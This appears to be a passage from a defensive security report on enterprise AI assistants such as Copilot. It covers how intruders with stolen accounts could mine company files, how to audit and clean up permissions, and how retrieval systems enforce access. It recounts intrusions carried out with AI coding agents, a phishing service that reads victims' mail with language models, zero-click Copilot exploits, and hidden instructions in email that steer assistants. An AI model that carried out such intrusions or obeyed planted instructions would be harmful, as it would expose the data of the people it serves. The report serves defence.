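A second Microsoft investigation, from September 2026, shows that intruders can also automate the search. It covers intrusions since May 2026 that often began with a phone call from someone pretending to be the IT help desk. The intruders then used software to list users, groups, sites and files through Microsoft Graph, which Copilot also uses to find its material. After that, they collected documents and mail.

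In one intrusion for which Microsoft gives a minute-by-minute timeline, the intruder signed in and passed the second authentication check within a minute, was listing the applications available to the account a minute later, and requested access to SharePoint and Outlook from minute 11 to minute 50. The sessions in this investigation lasted about an hour. Microsoft cautions that these sign-in records don't prove that anyone opened or downloaded a document.

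An hour is much closer to the half-hour search in the estimate than to the ten hours of browsing by hand. Against the four-hour defender, a one-hour search finishes undetected 84% of the time. The assistant therefore improves the intruder's chances by only 8 percentage points over automated search, compared with 74 over browsing by hand. It also saves little labour, since the automated search software already does most of the work.

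The comparison favors the automated search, because a list of files doesn't show which ones matter. An intruder with a complete list of SharePoint sites would see a folder called Heron without knowing that it contained the password for the door-badge system. They would have to copy the folder, probably along with many others, and sort through them later.

Attackers can now sort through stolen data with little effort. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes how a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The breaches affected tax records, the civil registry, vehicle records, patient files and electoral systems. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the intrusions and passed the stolen server data to a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for analysis. The results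 then guided the next round of intrusions.

Researchers recovered the operator's own servers, so the record is unusually complete. The operator gave the AI 1,088 instructions, about 120 for each agency, and the AI ran 5,317 commands in response. If the operator spent five minutes writing and checking each instruction, which is a guess, each agency took about ten hours of the operator's attention, from the break-in to the analysis.

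The Mexican operator analysed stolen data quickly enough to use the results in the same campaign. This weakens one of the assistant's supposed advantages over copying, which is that the intruder can use a password before anyone changes it. But the agencies evidently didn't shut the operator out in time, and a company that closes accounts within minutes would make it harder to use copied data this way. The data also came from servers, so it may have been more orderly than typical SharePoint files.

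Intruders can rent a service that analyzes a victim's email, even if they know nothing about AI. Check Point describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that takes over Microsoft accounts and uses language models to read up to 5,000 of the victim's messages. The models pick out bank details, payment deadlines and who reports to whom, and the service uses these details to draft fraudulent payment requests. It kept adding AI features after the security company Sekoia exposed it.

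These cases suggest that a competent intruder in 2026 would copy files instead of browsing by hand, so the assistant saves them only about $25 of labour per account. It saves much more for people who would have to browse because they lack the tools or knowledge to copy and analyse files. The next question is how many such people there are and what AI does for them.

### Skill as well as time

In 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, examined records people had left behind of their work with AI models, much of it criminal. It concluded that what people can achieve with AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Novices ended up with malware that technically worked but that they could hardly improve, while experts built highly effective tools.

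Talos describes one operator who understood bulk email well but had little programming ability. AI built the operator a platform that supported tens of millions of records. It also left a fault in sender authentication, so every message failed the check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began to restrict the mail. The operator spent much of their time with the AI repairing problems that its earlier changes had caused.

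The sample consists of people who carelessly left their records exposed, so it probably makes AI users look clumsier than they are. A more serious limitation is that Talos mostly studied people who were building software, whereas an intruder with a stolen account can use an assistant that the victim's IT department already maintains. Skill should matter less for asking it a question than for building a mail platform, though the intruder still has to recognise a valuable answer and know how to use it.

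A retail intrusion in September 2026 shows AI helping attackers who were struggling. According to Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026), the attackers first typed commands by hand on a web server, made spelling mistakes and ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. The next day, they submitted about 50 long scripts over roughly two hours with no typing errors. About 10 minutes after first examining the retailer's monitoring software, they had used one of its components to run commands on a second server. Symantec is highly confident that AI wrote the scripts and moderately confident that a person was passing the output back and forth. It observed no data theft.

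The contrast between the two days is weaker evidence that AI can replace skill than it seems. Symantec found similar scripts on other servers in the same network from three days before the hand-typed phase, so the group already had access to AI while it was struggling. A more capable member may have taken over. The case is one of dozens of AI-assisted attacks that Symantec, which sells security software, has investigated since May 2026, most of them in September.

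The attackers in the retail case used their own AI. It could supply general skill, such as how a widely used monitoring product works, but not the local knowledge that a victim's assistant offers immediately. As criminals' AI improves, they need the victim's assistant less for general skill, but the assistant keeps its advantage in local knowledge until they have copied the files.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes a much faster operation. A criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems set up a team of AI agents there and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the criminal built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions, and the agents dealt with faults without an operator.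 ITPro reports Google's view that this gave one actor the scale and speed usually associated with larger groups.

The six hours don't measure a search like the one in the estimate, because the agents used the first victim's systems as a base to scan for targets elsewhere, and the credentials belonged to third parties. The case also doesn't show that a beginner could do the same, because somebody had to write the agents' instructions, and a person who can write good ones probably knows the work already. Once written, however, instructions are easy to copy or sell, and EvilTokens sells its own. Talos's finding about skill may therefore apply much less to people who buy such tools than to those who build them.

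In September Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks used against real targets, but that may already be out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), from the end of October, describes recent intrusions that attackers had highly automated using agent systems. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the security company Unit 42 describes a ransomware case in which an attacker's agents did work that would normally take human teams about two weeks. The attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used leading AI models and had a reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 concluded from its own investigation that the agents had breached the network autonomously.

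Mandiant did not consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI. Kutscher's reason is that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. An enterprise assistant becomes useful to an intruder only after such a failure, for example when an employee approves a false sign-in prompt. Mandiant could therefore be right about why intruders get in even if assistants greatly increase what they find. Its judgement also covers a year when few accounts had Copilot, and AI did much more of the work in the 2026 cases above.

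### Has an intruder used a victim's assistant?

A web search and a news search in early December 2026 found no confirmed public case to support the claim that outside intruders already question their victims' enterprise assistants. Both searches were quick and could easily have missed a case that an incident report describes but leaves out of its summary.

The closest evidence is a line in the timeline from Microsoft's September investigation. Sixteen minutes after the first sign-in, the intruder's session reached a Microsoft 365 chat client, which Microsoft describes as access to collaboration, Teams and search services. This might include Copilot. Microsoft doesn't say that the intruder entered any queries, and a sign-in record couldn't show that.

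Insiders provide firmer examples, including the one in Unit 42's annual report who used their company's assistant against its systems. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a startup that sells monitoring for AI agents, says his company has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. He gives no number and names no company. If ordinary employees come across such material while doing their jobs, an intruder looking for it with the same account should be able to find it too.

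Other accounts of intruders using a victim's Copilot are warnings, including two from companies that sell security products. Varonis describes in detail how such an intruder would work but cites no real intrusion. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) follows an account thief who uses the victim's Copilot to choose the chief executive as the next target and to write to the executive in the victim's style. As the title suggests, this seems to be hypothetical.

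The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that intruders don't use assistants. For a rough calculation, suppose security companies published 40 detailed accounts of stolen Microsoft 365 accounts in 2026, and 6.5% of the stolen accounts had Copilot, the average share in the middle of the year. If half of the intruders who had Copilot used it, and half of the reports would have mentioned this, the chance of seeing no case is 52%. If every intruder who had it used it and every report mentioned it, the chance falls to 7%. The 40 reports and the two 50% rates are invented, and intruders who choose large companies would find Copilot more often than the average suggests. Even so, the lack of a case is mainly evidence against the idea that intruders nearly always use the assistant and that investigators nearly always notice.

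Investigators may well not notice that an attacker used AI search. Check Point found that all the AI operations in its digest were discovered through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, and none through victims' security controls. Barradell-Johns found that even mature organisations weren't monitoring their SharePoint agents for misuse. Records of AI interactions can exist, and a guide that Microsoft (2026) published in June explains how response teams can work out what data an interaction touched, but the records help only if someone checks them.

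Software flaws could also give attackers access to the same search without a stolen password. McCann (2026) reports in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* that Microsoft patched one such flaw, SearchLeak, in June 2026. The Next Web says it could have exposed a victim's emails, calendar entries and indexed files after one click. Three later flaws, called ReLeak, could be exploited with just an email, which the victim never had to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft had fixed all three by mid-November and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

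## Measuring how much one stolen account can reach

An intruder can browse by hand, copy everything or ask the assistant, but they can only take what the stolen account can open until they find a password that leads further. The $100 expected yield per stolen account in the cost estimate was a guess. A company can make a better estimate by auditing what its own accounts can open.

Few companies seem ready to do this. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. While 83% said they knew exactly who could open sensitive data at any moment, only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. Only 43% had finished a thorough review of permissions before deploying AI tools. Syskit,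 which ran the survey, sells software for governing Microsoft 365.

### The audit in order

The audit starts with data open to all staff, because each such file adds to the reach of every account. Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report* describes a good first report for Microsoft 365. The report covers every SharePoint site and every OneDrive, where staff keep their own files. For each, it counts the grants to "Everyone except external users", the broad sharing links, and the items with their own permissions. The first run takes up to five days, and administrators can repeat it every 30 days.

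The report ranks sites by how many people have access, which is misleading because grants to everyone and sharing links do not raise that number until people use them. A site open to 2,000 staff can appear with twelve users. An auditor should instead download the full list and sort it by the number of grants to everyone. Since August 2026 administrators have been able to list the individual files exposed this way, where before they could see only the sites, according to Microsoft (2026). Some other tools still report only sites. ShareGate, for example, warns that its assessment does not report grants to everyone on a single library or document. If the facilities manager opened only the Heron folder to everyone, and not the whole site, that assessment would miss it.

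The next step is to find broad links and broken permission inheritance. A link for people in the organisation works for any colleague who has it, and an "Anyone" link works without signing in. *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) confirmed in a test that Copilot searches a file shared through an organisation-wide link only for people who have opened the link. Unopened links therefore belong in a separate count, but they still matter because an intruder can find them in mailboxes and chats and click on them.

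Files in SharePoint normally inherit the permissions of their site. Inheritance breaks when someone gives a folder or file its own permissions, and tightening the site's permissions after that does not affect the item. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* gives the example of a folder that more people can open than the restricted library it sits in. Microsoft's report counts the items with their own permissions but doesn't show whether these are looser or stricter than the site's. Many are probably stricter, since people also break inheritance to lock a file down. An auditor can therefore use a high count to decide where to look, but not to measure how much is exposed.

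Permission reports show who can open a file but not what is in it, so the third step is to locate sensitive content. Microsoft's data-protection suite, Purview, has a default assessment that scans for content that is broadly accessible or unlabelled, and Microsoft recommends adding custom assessments for the sites with the most sensitive material. A separate report lists sites holding files with particular sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", which other controls can act on. This report is of little use at a company whose staff rarely label files.

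The auditor should search separately for stored passwords, since one working password can matter more than a thousand contracts. Scanners are fairly good at recognising cryptographic keys and access tokens, which tend to have a fixed format. A password typed into meeting notes looks like any other word, so the auditor should also ask teams where they keep theirs. An intruder would want the finished list of password locations more than almost anything on it, so the auditor should store it where only a few people can open it and the assistant can't search it.

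The last step is to compute reach for a sample of accounts without administrative rights. Administrators are few enough to check one by one. Microsoft offers a report, for up to 100 users per request, that lists every site each user can open, wholly or in part, directly or through a group. It gives an approximate number of files per site but doesn't count the sensitive ones, so the auditor has to match it against the content scan. Microsoft lists the access routes it covers as administration, ownership and membership, including membership through groups, so files open to everyone may be missing, and the auditor should add any that are.

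A random sample of 100 accounts is enough for most purposes. If 5% of accounts have an unusually wide reach, the chance that a random sample of n accounts includes none of them is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 accounts and 0.6% for 100. The auditor should report the median and highest reach, because a few extreme accounts can distort an average.

### Two measures, and one marketing account

Let R be the set of sensitive files an account can open and O the set of files its owner has opened in the last 90 days. Two measures describe the account:

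N = |R|, the number of sensitive files it can open

u = |R ∩ O| / |R|, the share of those files that its owner has used

N measures how much an intruder could reach, and u measures how much of it the owner seems to need. A file the account can open by several routes counts once. O should include only files the owner opened, because an assistant may read many files to answer one question, and counting those would make excessive access look necessary.

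This example uses a marketing employee at the company that is moving its head office. She worked in sales until two years ago. All the numbers are invented, and each file appears under only one route.

| How her account can open the files | Sensitive files | Opened in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing team's sites | 1,900 | 190 |
| Open to all staff | 6,400 | 10 |
| Sales sites from her old job | 2,300 | 0 |
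| Shared with her personally, or by links she has opened | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 11,000 | 220 |

Her account has N = 11,000 and u = 2%. Almost four fifths of the files it can reach are all-staff files or files from her old job, and these make up ten of the 220 files she opened. Suppose the company closes the sales sites to her and removes all-staff access to 6,000 files, leaving the 400 that all staff need. N falls to 2,700 and u rises to about 8%, and she keeps access to every file she opened recently.

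The account's expected yield won't fall in proportion to the number of files she can reach, because so much of it depends on passwords. If it did, it would drop from $100 to just under $25, roughly what half an hour's search with the assistant costs the intruder, and the account would no longer be worth attacking by any of the three methods. Suppose twelve of the 11,000 files contain passwords, and five of those passwords still work. Four are in files open to all staff, including the note about the door-badge system. The fifth is the administrator login for the company's website, in a document on the marketing team's own site. The permission clean-up removes her access to the first four but not to the website login, because she needs that document for her work.

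The 90-day window can also miss seasonal work. Someone who prepares the annual accounts may use a folder heavily in January and not at all for the rest of the year. Removing everything unused for 90 days would cut off access that some people still need, so a low u is a reason to ask the owner about the access.

### What security companies have measured

Companies that sell data-security software publish most of the figures on oversharing, based on scans of their customers' or prospective customers' systems. Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report Q1 2023* (2023) contains the most widely repeated figures, and its *Data Risk Report 2H 2023* (2024) updates them. More recent figures come from Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) and Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025).

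| Company | Finding | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Concentric AI, second half of 2022 | 16% of business-critical data overshared; 802,000 files at risk per organisation | 500 million records; customers averaged 1,995 staff |
| Concentric AI, second half of 2023 | 1.1 million records at risk per organisation | 1 billion records; customers averaged 2,501 staff |
| Varonis, 2025 | 90% of organisations have sensitive files open to all staff; over 25,000 sensitive folders open to all on average | 1,000 organisations; nearly 10 billion files and other items |
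| Cyera, July 2026 | Over 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee in a typical environment; 97% of sensitive data unlabelled | "Hundreds" of Microsoft 365 environments |

Several of these figures have changed meaning or date as other sources repeated them. Petri presents the 16% as a finding from 2025, but the data are from 2022. The mistake probably goes back to Concentric's own website, where *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* (Stone, 2025) attributes the 16% and the 802,000 files to "our most recent report". Because the data are from before Microsoft sold Copilot to companies, they describe the problem as it was before these assistants arrived and can't show whether it has grown or shrunk since.

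Concentric's report also gives 402 files at risk "per employee", but this is only 802,000 files divided by 1,995 employees. It doesn't measure how many files one account can open, because all 1,995 employees can open a file shared with the whole company. The more relevant number is the 160,078 business-critical files that Concentric found shared with everyone. That is about 3% of the five million business-critical files in an average organisation, and Stone gives the same share, so it seems to be an average per organisation. If so, each account could open about 160,000 such files, 400 times what the ratio suggests. However, the edition for the second half of 2023 repeats the number exactly, although it covers twice as many records. Concentric presumably copied it from an earlier edition, so it is hard to rely on for any later date.

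The newest edition of Concentric AI's report, *Data Risk Report 2H 2025*, gives two separate counts of sensitive records. According to the report, Copilot accessed almost three million per organisation in the first half of 2025, and organisations shared more than three million with outside domains, which made up 55% of all the files they shared externally. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) merges the two counts, so the records Copilot accessed appear to be 55% of the files shared externally. Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* reports them separately.

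TechRadar's headline also gives the number of records Copilot accessed as the number it can access, which is normally larger. Even the original count is odd. Concentric recorded just over 3,000 interactions with Copilot per organisation, so each would have touched about a thousand sensitive records, far more than anyone would read in one answer. The count may include files that Copilot's software touched in the background, but Concentric doesn't explain it. It doesn't show how much an intruder would learn from a question.

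Cyera has defined its figure of 23,000 sensitive files in two ways. In June 2026, Cyera's *How to Find and Fix Mislabeled Sensitive Data Before Enabling Microsoft Copilot* (2026) gave it as the number an average employee could open. In July, Cyera gave it as the number open to every employee. Both can be true only if employees can open almost no sensitive files beyond those open to everyone, which is hard to believe of anyone who works with contracts or customers. For the marketing account, the number it can open would be 11,000, and the number open to every employee would be 6,400.

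The labelling figures don't fit together either. If 97% of sensitive data has no label and 83% of the existing labels are wrong or too lenient, correct labels cover about 0.5% of it. But Cyera's *Why Data Security Will Make or Break Copilot Success* reports that 3.2% of sensitive files have accurate labels. That may be the share with any label, accurate or not. Both figures are low, and Varonis found labelled files at only one company in ten, so most companies probably can't yet rely on labels to find or protect their sensitive files.

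Varonis made a similar mistake in publicising its own report. The report says that 90% of organisations have exposed sensitive cloud data, but the press release, Varonis' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data*, says that 90% of sensitive cloud data is open to AI tools. The second claim isn't in the report and would be far more alarming, since an organisation with just one exposed file counts towards the first. Varonis's figure of 25,000 also doesn't confirm Cyera's 23,000, because Varonis counted folders, and a folder can hold any number of files.

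### How far to trust the figures

None of these samples is random. Companies that let a security firm scan their files may do so because they suspect a problem, which would make the averages too high. They may also care more about security than most, which would make the averages too low. Varonis doesn't explain how it chose its 1,000 organisations, and both it and Cyera offer readers a free assessment that could lead to a sale. Concentric's latest method raises its averages by leaving out values below 1,000, on the assumption that those customers had already fixed the problem. It also removed outliers, which may lower the averages.

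The Syskit survey relied on people's answers instead of system scans, and it found lower rates of exposure. In the survey, 41% of respondents said they had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions, and 33% said they had files shared with "Everyone". Varonis found exposed sensitive files in 90% of organisations. The questions and samples differ, but a scan also finds files that everyone has forgotten. I expect the true share to be closer to Varonis's figure, since a single exposed file is enough to count.

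Each firm also uses its own software to decide which files are "sensitive", and errors in that classification matter most where sensitive files are rare. Suppose a company has 15 million files, 2% of which are sensitive, and the classifier recognises 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags about 1.02 million files, of which only 285,000, or 28%, are sensitive. A company can check its own audit by reading 200 randomly chosen flagged files, which gives the share of correct flags to within about seven percentage points. Reading a sample of unflagged files would show roughly what the scan misses.

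Concentric judges whether a file is overshared by comparing its permissions with those of similar files. This is a sensible way to spot a single employment contract that engineers can open. It presumably works less well when a company has shared all its employment contracts too widely, because none stands out.

A stolen account can reach many files without causing a large loss. Many of the files are copies, and many others are legally sensitive but worth little to a criminal. Concentric found in 2025 that about a quarter of its customers' data was duplicate. None of these scans connects the number of exposed files to later thefts. In Syskit's survey, 90% of organisations had experienced or suspected an incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access within two years, but only 39% had confirmed one. Poireault doesn't say how many involved a stolen account.

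The published figures are good evidence that oversharing is common, but they are a poor guide to how bad it is at any one company. Administrators who have audited a hundred accounts at their own company no longer need the published figures to decide the assistant's scope.

### Cleaning up

Cleaning up permissions protects against all three ways of searching, including bulk copying. Settings that only narrow the assistant's search don't prevent bulk copying. Petri recommends first hiding the known sensitive sites from the assistant, then fixing ownership and broad access before "chasing edge cases". That order also makes sense for the marketing account, where permissions granted to everyone accounted for more than half of what it could reach.

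Somebody has to know who needs a site before replacing its grant to everyone with access for that group, and the site's owner is the obvious person to ask. Administrators can start a review in which the owner gets an email about the specific problem and checks the permissions. This only works if there is an owner, and 47% of Syskit's respondents named teams, groups and sites without one as a key concern. For urgent cases, Microsoft suggests a policy that limits a site to one group, which takes effect without waiting for the owner but may lock out people who need access.

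Links are easier to deal with because most of the work is changing settings. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends making links for specific people the default, so that sharing with the whole company becomes a deliberate choice. Since spring 2026, administrators can also make organisation-wide links expire, for example after 90 days, but the feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links* (2026), an existing link gets an expiry date only when someone next uses it. An unused link in a three-year-old email therefore still works, and if an intruder is the next person to click it, the expiry period starts only then. The audit should list old links to sensitive files so that their owners can delete them.

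A team that removes passwords from its documents first needs somewhere else to keep them, normally a password manager that lets several people share a login. Somebody must then change each password, because the old one may survive in earlier versions of the file, in duplicates and in email attachments, and an intruder may already have copied the folder. Passwords that programs use to log in are harder to change, because doing so can stop a payroll run or a backup until someone updates the program as well. This is often why nobody has changed them for years.

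### What it costs

The software may cost nothing extra. A company with at least one Copilot licence and a suitable base subscription gets the reports and the site restrictions. A company with only the more expensive E5 subscription gets a limited set of activity reports and no snapshots. Labour is the larger cost. Suppose a company has 300 sites open to all staff, each taking its owner and an administrator an hour between them, and 80 working passwords in documents, each taking an hour to move and change. That comes to 380 hours, or $19,000 at $50 an hour. These numbers are also invented, and they leave out helpdesk calls from people who lose access to something they need. Microsoft rates both the effort and the disruption to users as medium.

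Labelling takes longer. Cyera estimates that a traditional labelling project takes six to twelve months and says its own product cuts this to between three and six weeks. Both are a seller's estimates. A company can remove access grants that apply to everyone before it finishes labelling.

Some companies have instead delayed deploying the assistant. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by CoreView, which sells Microsoft 365 management software, in which two-thirds of organisations had postponed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Delaying Copilot does not make bulk copying any harder.

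### Why access drifts back, and how to see it

Microsoft attributes the return of oversharing to new files, new group members and accumulating sharing links, and Petri adds job changes. An employee who moves departments keeps the old access "for a while", the helpdesk turns to the next ticket, and nobody comes back to remove it, which is how the marketing employee kept her sales files. Removing access is easy to neglect because it solves nobody's immediate problem. Even companies that want to remove it struggle to do so. According to Digital IT News' *Netwrix Data and Identity Report Reveals Gaps in AI Security Readiness*, 76% of organisations can't immediately revoke standing access that people no longer need, though Netwrix sells software to address this problem.

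The problem is much older than the assistants. In 2019, Varonis scanned 785 companies and found that every employee could open 22% of folders (Security Magazine, *More than 1,000 Files Overexposed by Companies*, 2019).

If staff open another 500 sensitive files to everyone each month, within a year they will have replaced the 6,000 that the clean-up closed. At a steady rate, the average number open at any time is half of what builds up between clean-ups, or 3,000 files with a yearly clean-up and 750 with a quarterly one. Each quarterly clean-up should also be easier, since there are fewer files to deal with and the people who shared them still remember why.

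Microsoft recommends running the snapshot reports every quarter and, between them, monthly activity reports that show new sharing links and new grants to everyone. The activity reports cover only the last 28 days, so a company that runs them on the first of each month will miss up to three days. Running them every four weeks avoids this. In the snapshots, the count of grants to everyone is again a better measure than the number of users per site, which can stay flat while the whole company gains access.

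Repeating the reach measurements shows how much more or less an intruder could reach over time. Each quarter, the auditor can recompute N and u for the same hundred accounts and for a fresh random sample. If N rises by a similar amount in both groups, the likely cause is new files open to everyone. If it rises mainly in the original group, whose members have had time to change jobs and join projects, people are probably keeping access they no longer need. A company could set a limit in advance, such as a 20% rise in the median N, and start the next clean-up when N passes that limit instead of on a fixed date.

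## Checking that the assistant obeys file permissions

Cleaning up permissions only helps if the assistant applies them. Once the company in the example has closed its old sales sites to the marketing employee, the assistant should stop using those files in its answers to her. Whether it does depends on where the software checks her rights and how up to date its copy of those rights is. Checking permissions correctly doesn't fix oversharing, the problem that security experts stress in John's article.

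Search software needs an explicit check because it ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a restricted passage can match best. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, ran searches without any check on a system that held several groups' data. Between 98% and 100% of their probes brought up another group's data. Both authors work at Red Hat and propose their own design as the remedy. They state the requirement as two conditions, which a passage d must meet before it reaches the model for user u and question q:

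relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the weakest match the system accepts, and P is the permission rule. Products differ in when they apply P.

### Where the check can happen

If a system checks permissions before searching, it stores each passage with a list of who may read it, and the search skips passages whose list doesn't cover the user. This keeps restricted text from leaving the index, but the lists are copies of permissions held in SharePoint or another source system, and they can go out of date.

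Checking permissions after the search means picking the best matches from the whole index, then dropping any the user may not open. This is the easiest check to build, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "insufficient alone" because the search has already retrieved the restricted text and only one filter keeps it from the model. The check can also reveal that a restricted record exists while hiding its contents, according to *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026).

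The software can also check the user's current permissions in the source system just before it sends a passage to the model. This check reflects permission changes made even a minute earlier, but it adds delay and fails when the source system is down. The software then has to withhold the passage, though a developer who wants fewer error messages may be tempted to let it through.

For the most sensitive material, a company can keep a separate index that only cleared staff can search. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as strong protection, but the number of indexes grows quickly as staff groups overlap, and files that several groups share need several copies. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) proposes a compromise that sorts passages into sets by who may read them, and copies or merges the sets to stay within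 a storage budget.

### Half a result on average

Suppose a user may read 5% of an index, and the passages that match her question are spread evenly across the files she can and can't read. A system that fetches the ten best matches and then checks her permissions keeps 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 results on average. The chance that it keeps none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the assistant then reports that it found nothing, although the index may hold dozens of matching passages she could read.

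The system must fetch 200 results to keep ten on average, and 311 to be 95% sure of keeping at least ten. A system that filters first needs to fetch only ten.

The share of matching documents a user may open depends on the question. A payroll clerk who asks about payroll can probably open most of them. If the marketing employee asks about redundancies, the best 200 matches may all be in the personnel department's library, and the one announcement she may read could rank 201st. Arceo and Narsing describe the same problem in their design, where filtering after the search keeps the data safe but misses more results as the index grows. They therefore recommend databases that can filter during the search.

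Filtering first also makes the live check fast enough to be practical. If SharePoint takes 50 milliseconds to answer each request, checking 200 passages one after another takes ten seconds, while checking ten takes half a second. A sensible system therefore filters passages using the stored permissions, then checks the remaining few against the source. The live check blocks people who have lost access since the last update, but it doesn't help someone who has just gained access, because the outdated permissions have already removed those files from the results.

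*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers on protecting systems of this kind and concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites a study in which a search-then-filter design exposed restricted text in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts text that the search passed to the filter, as this design requires. If so, it measures how much depends on the filter rather than how much restricted text users saw.

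In one cited test, permission rules inside the database cut leaks from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If both versions faced 1,000 queries, the difference is two leaks, and a system that still leaked on 0.2% of queries would show none in 14% of such tests. The better argument for checking permissions early is that a later filter can't mishandle text it never receives.

Permission checks may miss a risk even when they all work. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a model can piece together a sensitive conclusion from individually harmless fragments. They consider it insufficient to verify a user's identity only before the search, and describe a design that rechecks permissions and removes sensitive details before any text reaches the model.

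### Permissions that reach the index late

Say the Heron folder holds 1,200 files, which the index has cut into 20 passages each. When the facilities manager closes the folder to all staff, the system has to rewrite the note on each of the 24,000 passages. If it does this once a day, the change takes 12 hours on average and up to 24. Until then, SharePoint blocks access to the files, but the assistant still quotes them. If an employee gets an answer whose source link leads to an "access denied" page, that is a good sign of this fault.

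The delay does little harm when a company shuts down a stolen account, because nobody can use that account to query the assistant. It matters when the company only narrows an account's rights, as it does during clean-ups and after job changes.

An index that records which groups may open a file, instead of which individuals, avoids part of the problem. If it looks up the marketing employee's groups each time she asks a question, removing her from the sales group takes effect at once, without any change to the index's notes. Changing who may open a folder still requires rewriting those notes.

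Arceo and Narsing's design assumes that the ownership recorded for a document when it enters the index never changes. That is reasonable for separate customers on a shared service, who rarely swap documents, but colleagues reshare folders every week. Chat history can cause a similar problem. Arceo and Narsing warn that a long conversation keeps text from earlier answers, so a system that doesn't recheck permissions at each turn can keep using a file after the user has lost access.

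### One powerful account behind a connector

A connector has to read a whole ticketing system to index it, so it usually signs in with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and has very broad rights. Permissions fail when the assistant also uses those rights to answer questions. A purchasing clerk can then get a ticket about the chief executive's laptop, because the ticketing system checks the service account's rights instead of the clerk's.

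Agents that act for users can have the same fault. Arceo and Narsing list it among the standard weaknesses of such agents. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent researcher's model for governing company AI, gives the example of a customer-support agent whose tool has broader permissions than the employee using it.

If the assistant fetches files through a service account without checking the user's own permissions, an intruder using a clerk's account can read nearly as much as an administrator. The audit would miss this because N, the number of sensitive files an account can open, is based on the clerk's own permissions and excludes files the service account fetches for her.

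The connector can enforce the source system's permissions by passing the user's identity to that system, which then applies its own rules, or by importing the permissions along with the data. Importing them requires matching each person's accounts across systems. If two employees have the ticketing usernames "jsmith" and "jsmith2", a wrong match gives one of them the other's permissions.

Shared service accounts also make logs less useful, because the ticketing system's log shows the same account behind every request. Sure's minimum record for each search contains the question, the identity of the user or agent, the decision to allow or refuse and the reason for it, and the source documents and their versions. With that record, an investigator can work out what a stolen account obtained even if the source system's log can't show it.

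### Answers that several people read

Checking only the asker's permissions isn't enough when other people can read the answer. If an executive asks the assistant a question in a group chat and it checks only the executive's permissions, it can quote board minutes to everyone in the chat.

In *Position*, a Microsoft paper, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose participant-aware access control, which lets the assistant use a document only if everyone involved in the exchange may read it. For an email reply, that means the sender, the recipient and anyone copied in. For a shared document, it means everyone who can read that document. If anyone lacks access, the assistant leaves the material out or, if a person reviews the draft before it is sent, asks the reviewer for consent.

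Bhatt and colleagues want a fixed rule because an outsider's email can carry hidden instructions that steer the assistant, and detection tools miss some of these. They also show that a confidential figure can get past a human reviewer in a draft that looks harmless. Consent is therefore useful only if the request names the restricted document. Asking the employee whether the draft looks fine would not be enough.

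The rule makes shared answers less complete. Before the clean-up, the marketing employee could open 11,000 sensitive files, but an answer in an all-staff channel could draw on only the 6,400 open to everyone. After the clean-up, such an answer could draw on only 400. Outside recipients usually can't open any internal files, so every useful reply to a customer would need consent. Staff will complain, and an administrator may be tempted to switch the check off. With the check off, an intruder with a junior account would benefit from every shared conversation in which a senior colleague uses the assistant.

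### Models trained on restricted documents

Some companies fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own documents so that it learns their vocabulary and habits. File permissions don't apply to what the model has learned. If the training documents include pay policies, the model may paraphrase them to anyone who uses it, and checks on the search index won't detect this because the answer doesn't come from the index.

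Bhatt and colleagues let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. A company that trains one model on everything might find that nobody may use it, so it has to choose documents and users together. For each distinct list of readers in the company, their method collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It picks the set of readers and documents for which the number of readers times the number of documents is largest.

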